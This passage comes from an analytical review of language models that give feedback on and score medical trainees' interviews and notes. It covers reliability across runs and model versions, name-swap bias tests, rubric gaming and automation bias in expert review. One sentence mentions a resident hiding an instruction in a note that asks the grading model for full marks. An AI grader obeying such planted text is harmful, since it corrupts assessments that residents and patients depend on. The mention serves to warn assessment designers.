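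The result also depends on the statistical model. When the researchers adjusted only for starting scores, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. It became significant only when they also adjusted for the complexity of the final case. That adjustment is sensible because the AI group had harder cases, but one clinician judged complexity on a scale invented for the study. The benefit appeared only in simpler cases, where the difference was 3.9 points. In more complex cases, the AI group scored slightly lower.

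The larger problem is that DeepSeek-V3 both gave the feedback and graded the final records. On a sample of 20 records, its scores agreed well with the average of two experts' scores (ICC 0.89). But students who had seen its comments knew what it checked for, and could have raised their scores by writing in a style it scored highly.

The researchers had an independent measure. Supervisors had watched every student with a patient for 15 to 20 minutes and rated them on the Mini-CEX, a standard form for observing clinical work. The paper reports that these ratings correlated with DeepSeek's scores, but it doesn't appear to report whether the AI group's ratings were higher. That comparison would have been a better test, though an imperfect one because the supervisors may have known who received AI feedback.

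Whether AI feedback appears to help can depend on who grades the trainees. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, 97 trainees practiced removing a simulated brain tumor. Those who received real-time AI feedback had significantly higher composite performance scores than those taught by a person, but experts who didn't know which group a trainee was in rated the two groups about the same (4.30 and 4.11). An AI tutor may improve trainees' scores on the measurements it uses without making a difference that surgeons can see.

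### A neurosurgery tutor that is not a language model

The clearest comparison between an AI tutor and a person who can see its data comes from the same research area. In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 88 medical students in Quebec to three kinds of teaching on a virtual reality simulator. The tutor, which is not a language model, measures instrument movements, force and the risk of bleeding five times a second. It compares these with experts' performance and gives a spoken instruction when the student is too far from the expert range for more than a second.

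One group heard the tutor. In another, a neurosurgery resident saw the tutor's alerts and read out its exact words. In the last group, a resident saw the same alerts but explained the problem in their own words. Students received feedback during four practice operations, then did another practice operation and a more realistic one without help.

On a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), students given the personalized teaching scored 0.20 points higher on the realistic operation than those with the tutor alone (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). They scored 0.26 points higher in the last practice operation with feedback. Students who heard the tutor's exact words from a resident also scored 0.23 points higher than those who heard them from the software, so some of the benefit may come from having a person there.

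The evidence for lasting learning is mixed. The three groups did not differ significantly in the final practice operation, which they did without feedback. One resident taught everyone in the personalized group, so the result may partly reflect that resident's teaching skill. The AI system also calculated the scores, but if anything this should have favored the AI tutor.

This doesn't show that a human teacher would improve on a language model's comments about an interview, because the tasks and systems are too different. But a residency program could easily use the same design. It could give residents a model's written feedback directly, have a faculty member read it to them unchanged, or have the faculty member use it to prepare their own comments. Comparing the three would show whether faculty add anything by adapting the feedback, or whether their presence is enough.

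| Study | Who learned | What the comparison isolates | Who or what scored the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavigne and colleagues | 247 medical students | Practice and feedback together | Faculty | Median 11.4 against 10.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 medical students | Mostly practice | Examiners | No significant difference |
| Borg and colleagues | 115 medical students, not randomized | Feedback | Rheumatologists | 7.39 against 6.68 out of 10 |
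| Hu and colleagues | 50 medical students, not randomized | AI feedback added to a teacher's | The same AI model | 11.15 against 9.09 out of 20 after adjustment |
| Giglio and colleagues | 87 medical students | A resident using AI data, against the AI tutor alone | The AI system | Resident ahead by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 |

Older trials had similar results. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which feedback from a language model improved students' clinical reasoning in simulated conversations (p = 0.049), and Cleaves cites another in which ChatGPT's feedback on clinical reasoning was as effective as an expert's. The models have changed since then, but immediate, specific comments probably still help students with structured tasks.

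### Do trainees trust the feedback and act on it?

Students mostly say they like AI feedback and find it clear, supportive and quick. However, Fruitman and colleagues cite a study across several institutions in which students found AI feedback easier to access and understand, but considered teachers' feedback more helpful and trustworthy.

Students may care more about who wrote their feedback than about what it says. In the mental status study, 71% of students who received GPT-4o's feedback thought it came from a faculty member. Their high ratings may therefore reflect how they respond to a detailed comment from a teacher more than how they would respond to one labeled as AI. A residency program would presumably tell its residents where the feedback came from, so it should expect a less favorable reaction than students had in this study.

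Residents can also trust feedback too much. *Beyond receiving* (Freeth and Carr, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of how residents use feedback from senior doctors. In one study, residents hesitated to dismiss a supervisor's feedback even when it contradicted their own view of what had happened. If residents treat confidently worded AI feedback the same way, their memory of the encounter won't protect them much from false comments.

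The review also describes what makes residents act on feedback. They preferred timely, specific suggestions, and comments like "needs more experience" frustrated them. Models are good at producing these suggestions quickly. But residents also described shame, defensiveness and anxiety about criticism, and a supervisor who knows the resident can choose when to raise a difficult point. Residents might find private criticism from software easier to accept, but the review covered only feedback from senior doctors.

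The closest evidence of what residents do with automated feedback comes from the small NYU pilot with admission notes. Most residents opened their dashboard, but their notes did not improve significantly. Today's models can give more specific feedback and could well do better, but the pilot is a warning that residents can look at feedback and carry on as before.

### From simulation to real patients

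None of the learning trials described here measured how residents cared for real patients. Hu and colleagues came closest, but they assessed only the records that students in Shenzhen wrote about patients on the wards.

Recent reviews have found the same gap elsewhere. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, found no source that followed learners from practice with AI into appointments with real patients. *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education* found limited evidence of lasting changes in behavior or of benefits in patient care. It includes a study of ChatGPT-assisted pediatric teaching in which learners did better on the Mini-CEX than those taught traditionally, although their theoretical knowledge scores were similar. That study tested a whole approach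 to teaching, so it can't isolate the effect of feedback.

The evidence on human feedback has a similar gap. Freeth and Carr found no study that followed residents' action plans over the long term or measured their effect on clinical practice. It would be unfair to reject AI feedback for lacking evidence that supervisors' feedback also lacks. But a supervisor who gives poor advice may later see the resident act on it and correct it, which a model that has only a transcript cannot do.

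A useful trial in residents could be simple. A program could randomly assign half its residents to receive AI feedback on encounters that faculty already observe, with usual teaching continuing for everyone. Two or three months later, faculty who didn't know which residents had received the AI feedback could watch each resident with several real patients and record whether the problems identified at the start were still there.

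## How stable and how fair are a model's scores?

A program that follows residents over several months needs a score of 3 to mean the same thing in December as it did in July. The better models mostly give the same scores when rerun under the same conditions, but a different prompt or a newer model can move a whole group's scores up or down. Fairness is harder to judge because researchers have rarely tested whether a trainee's name, accent or writing style changes the score for the same performance.

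### One summary, scored five times

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability at the Charité hospital in Berlin using 122 short case summaries that medical students had written about six virtual patients. Two experts agreed on scores for six features of each summary, including whether its facts were correct and whether it narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Four models then scored every summary five times in a row.

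The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. They also tried four prompts. The simplest contained the case and the rubric, and the most detailed added three scored examples with reasons for the scores and an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Kappa between runs, plainest prompt | Kappa between runs, fullest prompt | Exact match with experts, plainest prompt | Exact match with experts, fullest prompt |
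|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.92 | 58% | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 0.80 | 76% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.52 | 48% | 60% |

With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores from run to run but disagreed with the experts on 41% of them. Adding only "Let's think step by step" to GPT-4o's prompt raised its kappa between runs from 0.59 to 0.94, but its agreement with the experts stayed at 58%. Changing the prompt can therefore make a model's scores much more repeatable without making them more accurate.

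The paper also reports ICCs of at least 0.88 for every model, including Mistral 7B, a small model that a hospital can run itself. But these ICCs are for the average of five runs. An ICC of 0.88 for that average corresponds to about 0.59 for a single run, which is much more consistent with Mistral 7B's low kappa. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a high ICC with a low kappa could mean that a model's scale is offset from the experts'. That seems wrong, because both statistics compare a model's scores only with its own scores from other runs.

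Human graders aren't perfectly consistent either. In the study by Sidali and colleagues, three graders marked the same short answers again at least three months later, and each grader's two sets of scores agreed with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between 0.85 and 0.98. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.93 on the same answers, so the best models can be about as consistent as people when scoring short written answers.

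### Small changes to the prompt

In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 third-year medical students in Germany, who each interviewed four fictional patients. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored the transcripts on eight items, each from 1 to 5. The researchers ran both models at a low and a higher temperature, with either an ordinary prompt or one that told the model to pretend to be an expert.

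Scores were fairly repeatable for seven of the eight combinations, with ICCs of about 0.76 to 0.87. These ICCs are based on each student's average over four interviews, so a score from one interview would probably be less repeatable.

Agreement with the human raters depended mostly on the model. GPT-4o's ICCs with them were 0.41 to 0.57, about the same as the raters' agreement with each other (0.45). GPT-4o mini's were below 0.20, even though its four versions agreed with one another at 0.60 to 0.81. A program that averages several runs of one model may therefore get a more precise score that is still wrong.

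GPT-4o mini's average score ranged from 3.5 to almost 3.9 depending on its settings, compared with 3.19 for the human raters. GPT-4o's average stayed between about 3.3 and 3.4 at all settings. Telling GPT-4o mini to act as an expert raised its average by 0.27 points at the low temperature and worsened its agreement with the human raters.

Examples can also reduce a model's agreement with experts. In the Charité study, three scored examples without reasons lowered Mistral Large's agreement from 0.82 to 0.73 on Gwet's coefficient, an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to how common each score is. Adding the reasons raised it to 0.85. Prompt formatting matters too. While developing their prompts, Stadler and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral 7B sometimes confused the case description with the student's summary, so they added clearer markers between the two.

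Grading several trainees in the same conversation can affect their scores. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate software engineering courses, found that earlier grading in a session affected later scores, and it recommends a separate session for each submission. In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*, the researchers gave GPT-o1 Pro one transcript at a time but gave GPT-5 Pro batches of three or four. Some of the 12-point gap between the models for one attending physician could come from this difference.

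Switching models is safer when they score against a concrete checklist. Nolan and Burke found that ChatGPT and Gemini agreed at a kappa of 0.84 on whether students had covered 55 history items. Hirosawa and colleagues found far less agreement between GPT-5.2 and Gemini on broader six-point ratings.

### GPT-4 was generous and GPT-5.2 was strict

Model severity differed between two studies, two years apart, from Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. The earlier study, *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4 gave students higher scores than physicians did in four of six domains. In the later study, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave residents much lower scores than educators did.

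| | GPT-4 study | GPT-5.2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Date of model scoring | January 2024 | January 2026 |
| Trainees | 11 fifth-year students | 20 first- and second-year residents |
| Cases | Abdominal pain | Abdominal pain and chest pain |
| Patient | Actor | Actor for one case, chatbot for the other |
| What the physicians assessed | Video and a written note | Transcript, including the resident's assessment and plan |
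| What the model assessed | Transcript and the written note | The same text as the physicians |
| Overall score out of 6, physicians and model | 4.0 and 5.0 | 5.18 and 3.68 |
| Management score, physicians and model | 4.0 and 6.0 | 5.20 and 2.93 |
| Overall ICC | 0.00 | 0.04 |

(The GPT-4 study reports medians, with the overall score converted here from a total out of 36. The GPT-5.2 study reports means.)

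GPT-4 scored students about 1 point higher than the physicians did, while GPT-5.2 scored residents 1.5 points lower than the physicians did. Nearly half of that change came from the physicians, who scored the residents about 1.2 points higher than the students, as residents should do better. The rest came from the models, because GPT-5.2 gave the residents lower scores than GPT-4 had given the students.

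GPT-4 may have scored generously partly because it had different material. Physicians could watch a student examine the patient badly, while GPT-4 had only the transcript and the student's written findings. The rubrics and prompts also differed. Hirosawa and colleagues rightly say that they can't attribute the reversal to the newer model alone.

A much better test would give both models the same transcripts and prompt. This may no longer be possible, because Hirosawa and colleagues report that later updates made the exact versions they used inaccessible. Their paper came out less than six months after they ran the models.

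### Checking again after each update

Upgrading automatically to a newer model can also make grades less accurate. On the short answers from Paris, o3 agreed with the human majority at an ICC of 0.82 to 0.89, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.77 to 0.79. GPT-5's average error was 0.12 to 0.13 points on a one-point scale, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for o3.

If a program scored residents' interviews in July and December but switched to a stricter model in October, the whole class would seem to get worse. If it scored half the class before the switch and half after, the second half would be at a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues warn against using human raters for some students and models for others, and the same reasoning applies to two versions of a model.

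A program can reduce these problems by using a dated version of a model through the developer's programming interface, as Stadler and colleagues did, instead of a chat website that may change without notice. It should also keep a fixed set of performances that faculty have scored carefully. Before switching to a new version, staff should score the whole set with the old and new versions and compare the averages, the spread and the pass/fail decisions. They should do the same after changing the prompt or the transcription software.

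Fifty performances would give a fairly precise estimate of the average change in score. If the changes had a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.2 points either side of the average. But a random 50 might include only two or three failing performances, so the set needs extra weak and borderline ones.

### Older results and current models

Studies often appear long after developers have replaced the models they tested. Stadler and colleagues published in October 2026 and Sidali and colleagues in November 2026, but both used models available in the summer of 2025.

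Some findings should still apply to the models of late 2026. Even a better model can't see a physical examination in a transcript, or agree with both educators when they give different scores. Other failures may have disappeared. Mistral 7B, for example, occasionally gave scores outside the rubric's scale, but none of the larger models in the Charité study did.

Severity is much harder to predict. The GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 results don't show how generously or strictly a current model would score with a particular program's rubric. A more capable model might agree less with lenient faculty because it detects real faults that they miss. An older model's failure is therefore a poor reason to reject a current model, which needs local testing even if older models did well.

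### Bias that comes from faculty

A model can treat some residents unfairly because the faculty comments or ratings it uses are already unfair. It can also add its own bias, or work from transcripts that contain more mistakes for some speakers than for others. A program needs a separate test for each problem.

*Association of Gender With Learner Assessment in Graduate Medical Education* found gender differences in internal medicine residents' scores after statistical adjustment. Women scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than men on communication in the second year, and men scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on medical knowledge in the third. *Impact of faculty and resident gender on milestone evaluations in anesthesiology residency* also found signs that gender affected evaluations in a US program. But it cites a Canadian study of anesthesiology residents that found no gender difference,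 where faculty had received training on the assessment tools.

These gaps might reflect bias, real differences in performance, or both. If they reflect bias, a model trained on the ratings would learn it. High agreement with faculty would then partly measure how well the model reproduces their bias, and a fairer model could appear less accurate.

A model without further training can pick up the same bias from the wording of the comments. If supervisors call women "caring" and men "decisive" for similar work, replacing names and pronouns with an X won't remove the difference in wording.

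### Changing only the name

Researchers can test whether a model adds bias by changing only the trainee's name, gender or ethnicity while keeping the performance identical. No published study appears to have done this with scores for residents' interviews or notes, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write letters for imaginary applicants to orthopedic surgery residencies. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the applicant was Hannah or Eric. The letters for the two applicants were about equally long and equally positive, but Hannah's used slightly more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication.

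Mao and colleagues call these differences systematic, which seems too strong. They tested 30 measures of language, not counting two that checked for gendered words, so one or two significant results would be likely by chance. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. When the researchers named every applicant Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three disappeared and a different one appeared. But the study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so it doesn't rule out a small bias.

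The clearest example involving scores comes from schools. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples paired with different descriptions of the student. Scores tended to be lower when the description suggested a low income or an underperforming school. That model is long out of date, but the result is a good reason to leave background details out of a prompt.

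Feedback can change as well. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that replacing words such as "he" with "she" in student essays changed the models' comments. Essays with female cues often received more direct instructions, while those with male cues received suggestions like "You could develop...". A resident might never notice this difference, because each comment looks reasonable on its own.

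Bias also varies by model, so a program should repeat any name-swapping test when it changes models. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* swapped the gender in older people's care records and found differences in Gemma's summaries but not in Llama 3's. Evidence on race is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, includes one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups and another that found no significant difference in its diagnostic accuracy.

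Faculty ratings are a useful comparison for a model's scores. In *Beyond the Scores*, 18 emergency physicians rated male- and female-presenting residents on seven assessments. Their ratings did not differ significantly by gender on six. On the seventh, leading a resuscitation, the man's average rating was about one point lower than the woman's on a five-point scale. A model with a small bias could be fairer than faculty, but its bias would apply to every resident it scores.

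### Why 24 residents are too few

Partin and colleagues found no significant gender difference in their milestone study, but this is very weak evidence of fairness because the sample was so small. A study of 24 residents, split evenly between men and women, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large gap. It would detect a gap of 0.25 standard deviations, similar to those in internal medicine, less than 10% of the time. Detecting that smaller gap reliably would take about 500 residents.

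Other samples are even less informative. Only two of the 20 residents in the GPT-5.2 study were women. *What Platform Scores Miss* compared AI teaching for 7 male and 15 female students and found no significant difference, but its researchers sensibly warn that this result shouldn't count as evidence of equity.

Name-swapping needs far fewer residents because it compares scores for the same transcript under different names. The comparison also does not depend on whether men and women in the sample performed equally well.

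### Accents, languages and writing style

If a resident asks, "Any numbness?" and the transcription software writes, "Any numbers?", the model may mark the question as missing. If this happens more often with one accent, residents with that accent will lose points even if the model treats every transcript the same way.

Most of the interview studies can't show how large this problem is, because people prepared or corrected the transcripts. In the GPT-4 study, one researcher typed out each interview and another checked it against the video. A residency program could test its own system by manually correcting a sample of automatic transcripts and having the model score both versions. If residents with one accent gain more points from the corrections than others, the transcription is unfair to them.

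There is also little evidence on how well models score in different languages. GPT-4o did about as well as human raters on Jung's German interviews, but the Charité study had only 41 German summaries, too few to analyze separately. The poor agreement in Japanese could be due to the language, the prompt or disagreement among the educators themselves. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest comparing scores for the Japanese originals with scores for English translations, which would help tell these explanations apart.

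Removing a name doesn't necessarily hide a trainee's background. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research showing that models can infer students' identities from their essays and favor standard academic English. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether this affects scores, using writing style instead of a demographic label as the signal. To test this with residents' notes, a clinician could rewrite one in more polished English without changing its medical content. A higher score for clinical reasoning would mean that the model is partly grading the English.

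Programs should also be careful with software that claims to detect AI-written text. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students who aren't native English speakers, cites evidence that detectors wrongly labeled more than half of such students' essays as AI-generated. Detectors are separate from the models that score notes, but a program might be tempted to use them together.

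### Writing and speaking for the grader

Once residents know the rubric, they can adapt to it. They could add a ranked list of diagnoses to every note, or say "that must be difficult" at regular intervals to earn a point for empathy. They could also try hiding an instruction to the model in a note, such as a request for full marks.

Some of what residents do to satisfy a rubric is harmless or even useful. A resident who asks every patient about allergies because the rubric requires it has still learned to ask. It becomes a problem when a resident can earn a point by using the right phrase without having the skill. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* found that a GPT-4 grader sometimes gave high accuracy scores to well-structured answers that contained clinically important mistakes. Those answers came from AI systems, but a grader might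 also overrate a resident who sounds confident and well organized.

Longer answers may also receive higher scores, depending on the model. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* examined scores for AI-written health answers. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher score were 1.20 times as high with human raters and with GPT-5, 2.57 times as high with Claude and 3.38 times as high with Gemini. The rare-disease study found only weak correlations between length and score, although it didn't vary length separately from content.

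The Japanese residents' interviews with actors produced longer transcripts than their interviews with the chatbot, with medians of about 1,750 and 1,280 characters. Educators scored the actor interviews 0.58 points higher and Gemini scored them 0.53 higher, but GPT-5.2 scored them only 0.09 higher. Educators and Gemini may have rewarded length, or the residents may simply have done better with a person.

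*GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* describes a useful statistical test of whether length still predicts the model's score after accounting for the scores of three human examiners. A residency program could also test the effect of length directly by adding a paragraph of true but irrelevant information to some old notes and scoring them again. If the scores rise, residents will soon learn to write longer notes, which take their colleagues more time to read.

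## Where is expert review still needed, and does it work?

A clinician should check a model's score or comment before it can affect a resident's record, progress or independence. Feedback that only the resident sees needs much less checking. But review protects residents less than it appears to, because people who see a model's answer before forming their own often repeat its mistakes. Programs therefore need to plan both what faculty review and how they review it.

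### What an error would cost

| Use | What an error costs | Who could notice it | Review that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice | A wrong or missed lesson | The resident, if the error is about what they said or did | Clinicians test the tool first, then check samples |
| Feedback kept on file | A false statement that later readers may believe | Someone who saw the encounter | The observer reads and edits every comment |
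| Milestone rating | The wrong level, and help that comes late or isn't needed | Committee members who read the comments themselves | The committee sets its own level before seeing the model's |
| Remediation or dismissal | A damaged career, or a struggling resident who gets no help | The resident and the faculty who worked with them | Faculty go back to the original evidence and observe the resident again |
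| Unsupervised care | Harm to a patient | Possibly nobody until the harm occurs | Faculty watch the resident do the work |

Residents can notice some errors when they practise privately, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students who hadn't yet started clinical placements. After using AI, 65 of them diagnosed more accurately and 26 less accurately. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they couldn't judge from feeling influenced whether it had helped. Although residents know more than these students, a clinician should still try out each practice case before residents use it, especially if the feedback covers treatment.

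Feedback from a resident's private practice sessions can also end up on file without anyone deciding that it should. A program might buy a practice tool, then give the program director a dashboard of everyone's scores. A comment that was harmless as a prompt for the resident could then influence a committee six months later. Programs should decide who will see the results and tell residents before they start.

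Milestone ratings that are too high are as worrying as ratings that are too low. GPT-4o mini rated first-year residents at Penn State more than a level higher than their committee did, and a resident who needs help is unlikely to complain about a high rating. The committee can catch such an error only if its members read the comments themselves.

Remediation ranges from an extra coaching session to a formal plan that delays graduation. A model's flag is a reasonable basis for a conversation with the resident, because an unnecessary conversation does little harm. Because the flag alone doesn't justify a formal plan, faculty should first review the recording or note behind it, then watch the resident with new patients.

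Allowing a resident to provide care unsupervised requires the most direct evidence, because no supervisor will be there to catch mistakes. Under ACGME's rules, the program director and faculty must decide how much independence each resident gets. A model's score for a resident's interview could be a small part of that decision, but it can't show whether the resident will recognize a bleeding patient on a night shift.

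### Four arguments for keeping a clinician involved

There are four reasons for expert review: missing context, limited evidence, accountability and the resident's right to an explanation. Each supports a different kind of review.

Faculty often have information about an encounter that the model lacks. A supervisor may remember that the resident cut an interview short because the patient was in pain, while the transcript shows only that some questions weren't asked. This is a reason to have someone who was there do the review, because a clinician who reads the same transcript a month later has medical knowledge but no extra context.

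The evidence for high-stakes use is also limited. The interview and milestone studies included few residents, and none followed them after a program had acted on a model's scores. Better studies could weaken this argument for expert review within a few years. Faculty assessment tools often have little validation too, which makes it harder to justify treating a faculty member's opinion as the final check, but doesn't make an untested model safer.

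Accountability means that someone has to answer for the decision. Unlike a model, a program director can appear before an appeals panel, admit a mistake and change the outcome. But a director who signs 40 letters without reading them is only formally responsible, and the residents are no better protected than if the software had sent the letters itself. Reviewers need enough time, access to the original evidence and the authority to overrule the model.

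A resident who faces dismissal also needs reasons they can dispute. They can answer "You didn't call for help when the patient's blood pressure fell on October 12" with a phone record or a witness, but "The model gave you a 2 for judgment" gives them almost nothing to contest. Asking the model for an explanation doesn't fully solve this, because the explanation may not describe how it produced the score. This argument seems the most durable of the four, since it would still apply if models became more accurate than faculty.

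### Are faculty too inconsistent to check a model?

One objection to expert review is that faculty disagree so much that their review may add more error than it removes. If two educators score the same interview a point apart, it isn't clear why either should overrule a model that gives it nearly the same score every time.

Strict and lenient assessors partly cancel each other out, as they do in an OSCE, while one model's strictness affects every score. If assessors' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging the scores of nine assessors reduces that to about 1.7 points. A model that is 5 points too strict will still be 5 points too strict after nine assessments. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success*, a study of OSCEs at Paris-Saclay medical school, gives some support to this argument because it found that differences between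 examiners seemed to come more from individual behavior than from rank or specialty. Such individual errors are more likely to cancel out than errors that all senior doctors share.

A program can subtract an error if it is constant. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI system's marks on handwritten university exams with human marks. The correlation was 0.97, but the AI's marks were 0.68 higher on average, even though it had three detailed rubric files. The paper recommends human grading for students close to a grade boundary, where small disagreements can change the result.

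Errors tied to a particular resident are more serious. If a model underrates people who speak briefly, a resident with that habit will lose points in July, September and November. The committee may treat the three low scores as separate pieces of evidence, when they could all come from the same mistake. Nine faculty members may share some biases but are less likely to share all of them.

The objection is much stronger when a resident has only one or two assessors. Averaging can't help a resident whose only supervisor is very strict. Comparison with a model's scores could reveal this, particularly if the supervisor scores every resident far below the model while other faculty don't. This is a good reason to use models to check faculty. It also suggests that a second faculty member should independently score the performance when a result is borderline and has serious consequences.

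### What instructors corrected in an AI scribe's drafts

The most direct evidence on reviewing AI-written feedback comes from a randomized trial at Yale, *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* (Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 13 instructors who taught first-year students to interview patients. Each student interviewed an actor for 20 minutes while an instructor and three other students watched. The group then gave spoken feedback for 10 minutes.

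Six instructors wrote their feedback forms without help. The other seven ran an AI scribe on a smartphone during the session. GPT-4o then summarized the spoken feedback from the transcript, and the instructor edited this draft before submitting it. The model's instructions were to summarize what people had said without adding feedback.

| | Written without AI (32 forms) | AI draft before editing (61) | AI draft after editing (62) |
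|---|---|---|---|
| Median EFeCT score, from 0 to 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Median length in words | 45.5 | 344 | 312.5 |
| Statements that misrepresented the session | Not checked | 8 of 117 | 1 of 117 |
| Statements about events that weren't in the transcript | Not checked | 2 of 117 | 2 of 117 |

The 117 statements came from eight drafts, so the ten errors average more than one per draft. Instructors corrected seven of the ten, which the paper describes as most of the errors, but its table indicates that they left both invented statements uncorrected. Two cases are too few to show that inventions are harder to catch, but an instructor who has just taught four students in a row could easily read about a plausible event and assume it happened.

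The instructors were also in an unusually good position to find mistakes. They had watched the interviews and submitted 95% of the edited forms the same day. They knew researchers would examine their work, and Talwalkar and colleagues describe them as diligent reviewers. A program director editing a letter about six months of training, most of which they hadn't seen, would probably catch fewer errors.

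The AI-assisted forms had higher EFeCT scores, meaning they contained more of the elements of good feedback, but this doesn't show that editing helped, because the unedited drafts scored at least as well. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the statistical tests treated the forms as independent, although each instructor wrote several, and because the raters correctly recognized 94% of the AI-assisted forms.

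The paper reports no observed increase in effort, but instructors averaged 54 with AI and 47 without it on a 100-point scale of mental workload. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 8 points lower with AI to 23 points higher, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial increase. Instructors had to copy text between three systems, which a finished product could avoid. The trial is evidence that AI can produce fuller feedback forms, but it doesn't show whether this saves faculty work.

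Some errors would be difficult to notice even on the same day. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* found 18 errors in five AI-written notes from simulated handoffs, in which trainees transferred a patient from the operating room to intensive care. In one, the trainee said "phenylephrine" but the note recorded "ephedrine", a different drug that also raises blood pressure. A reviewer who didn't remember the exact word would have no reason to question "ephedrine".

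Students may well benefit from feedback that people and models write together. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial in an economics course with 354 students. Teaching assistants either wrote feedback on essays alone or received AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. Students who received AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better, and the gains were larger when the teaching assistants adopted more suggestions. But no students received feedback from the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the teaching assistants' checking improved the AI's feedback.

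### Experts often follow a wrong answer

Automation bias and anchoring could each turn expert review into a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Anchoring is a related problem, in which a person's judgment stays too close to the first number they see.

Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch's team gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

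The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict how often faculty would miss a real model's errors. But the sequence is realistic, because a program would probably pilot a model and find that it did well, and its reviewers would then be less alert when errors appeared.

Language models' mistakes can also mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which physicians trained in AI received AI advice either with or without deliberate errors. They could ignore the advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes the whole difference to AI exposure, which is an overstatement because both groups received AI advice, and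 part of the gap may reflect how much the error-free advice helped.

Graders show a similar pattern. The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou told PsyPost that her team wanted to test the usual reassurance that "a human will check its work". Silicon Canals reports that the team showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a plainly wrong score, such as five points for answers worth eight. The work was identical for everyone, but some teachers believed AI had assigned the score and others believed a teacher had. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the gap in grading fairness was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label.

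The AI label made the gap 22% larger, so the gap must also have existed without it. Teachers were therefore too slow to correct harsh scores from colleagues as well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier study of clinicians in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was attributed to AI. Hiding the score itself should reduce anchoring more than hiding its source, which probably won't prevent it.

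Other studies are more reassuring. In a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI answers misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled pathologists in about 10% of the cases where it could have. A model that scores interviews is likely to be wrong much more often, which would give reviewers many more chances to adopt a wrong answer.

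*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying of the assessment in ordinary practice, but weaker evidence about rare errors, because a physician could adopt one dangerous mistake without changing their notes much overall.

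Telling reviewers to be careful probably isn't enough. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module, cites one study in which a short course on AI didn't reduce overreliance, and another in which people skeptical of AI caught more of its errors. Seniority may reduce overreliance. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among those at the higher level of training, though they read written cases instead of images.

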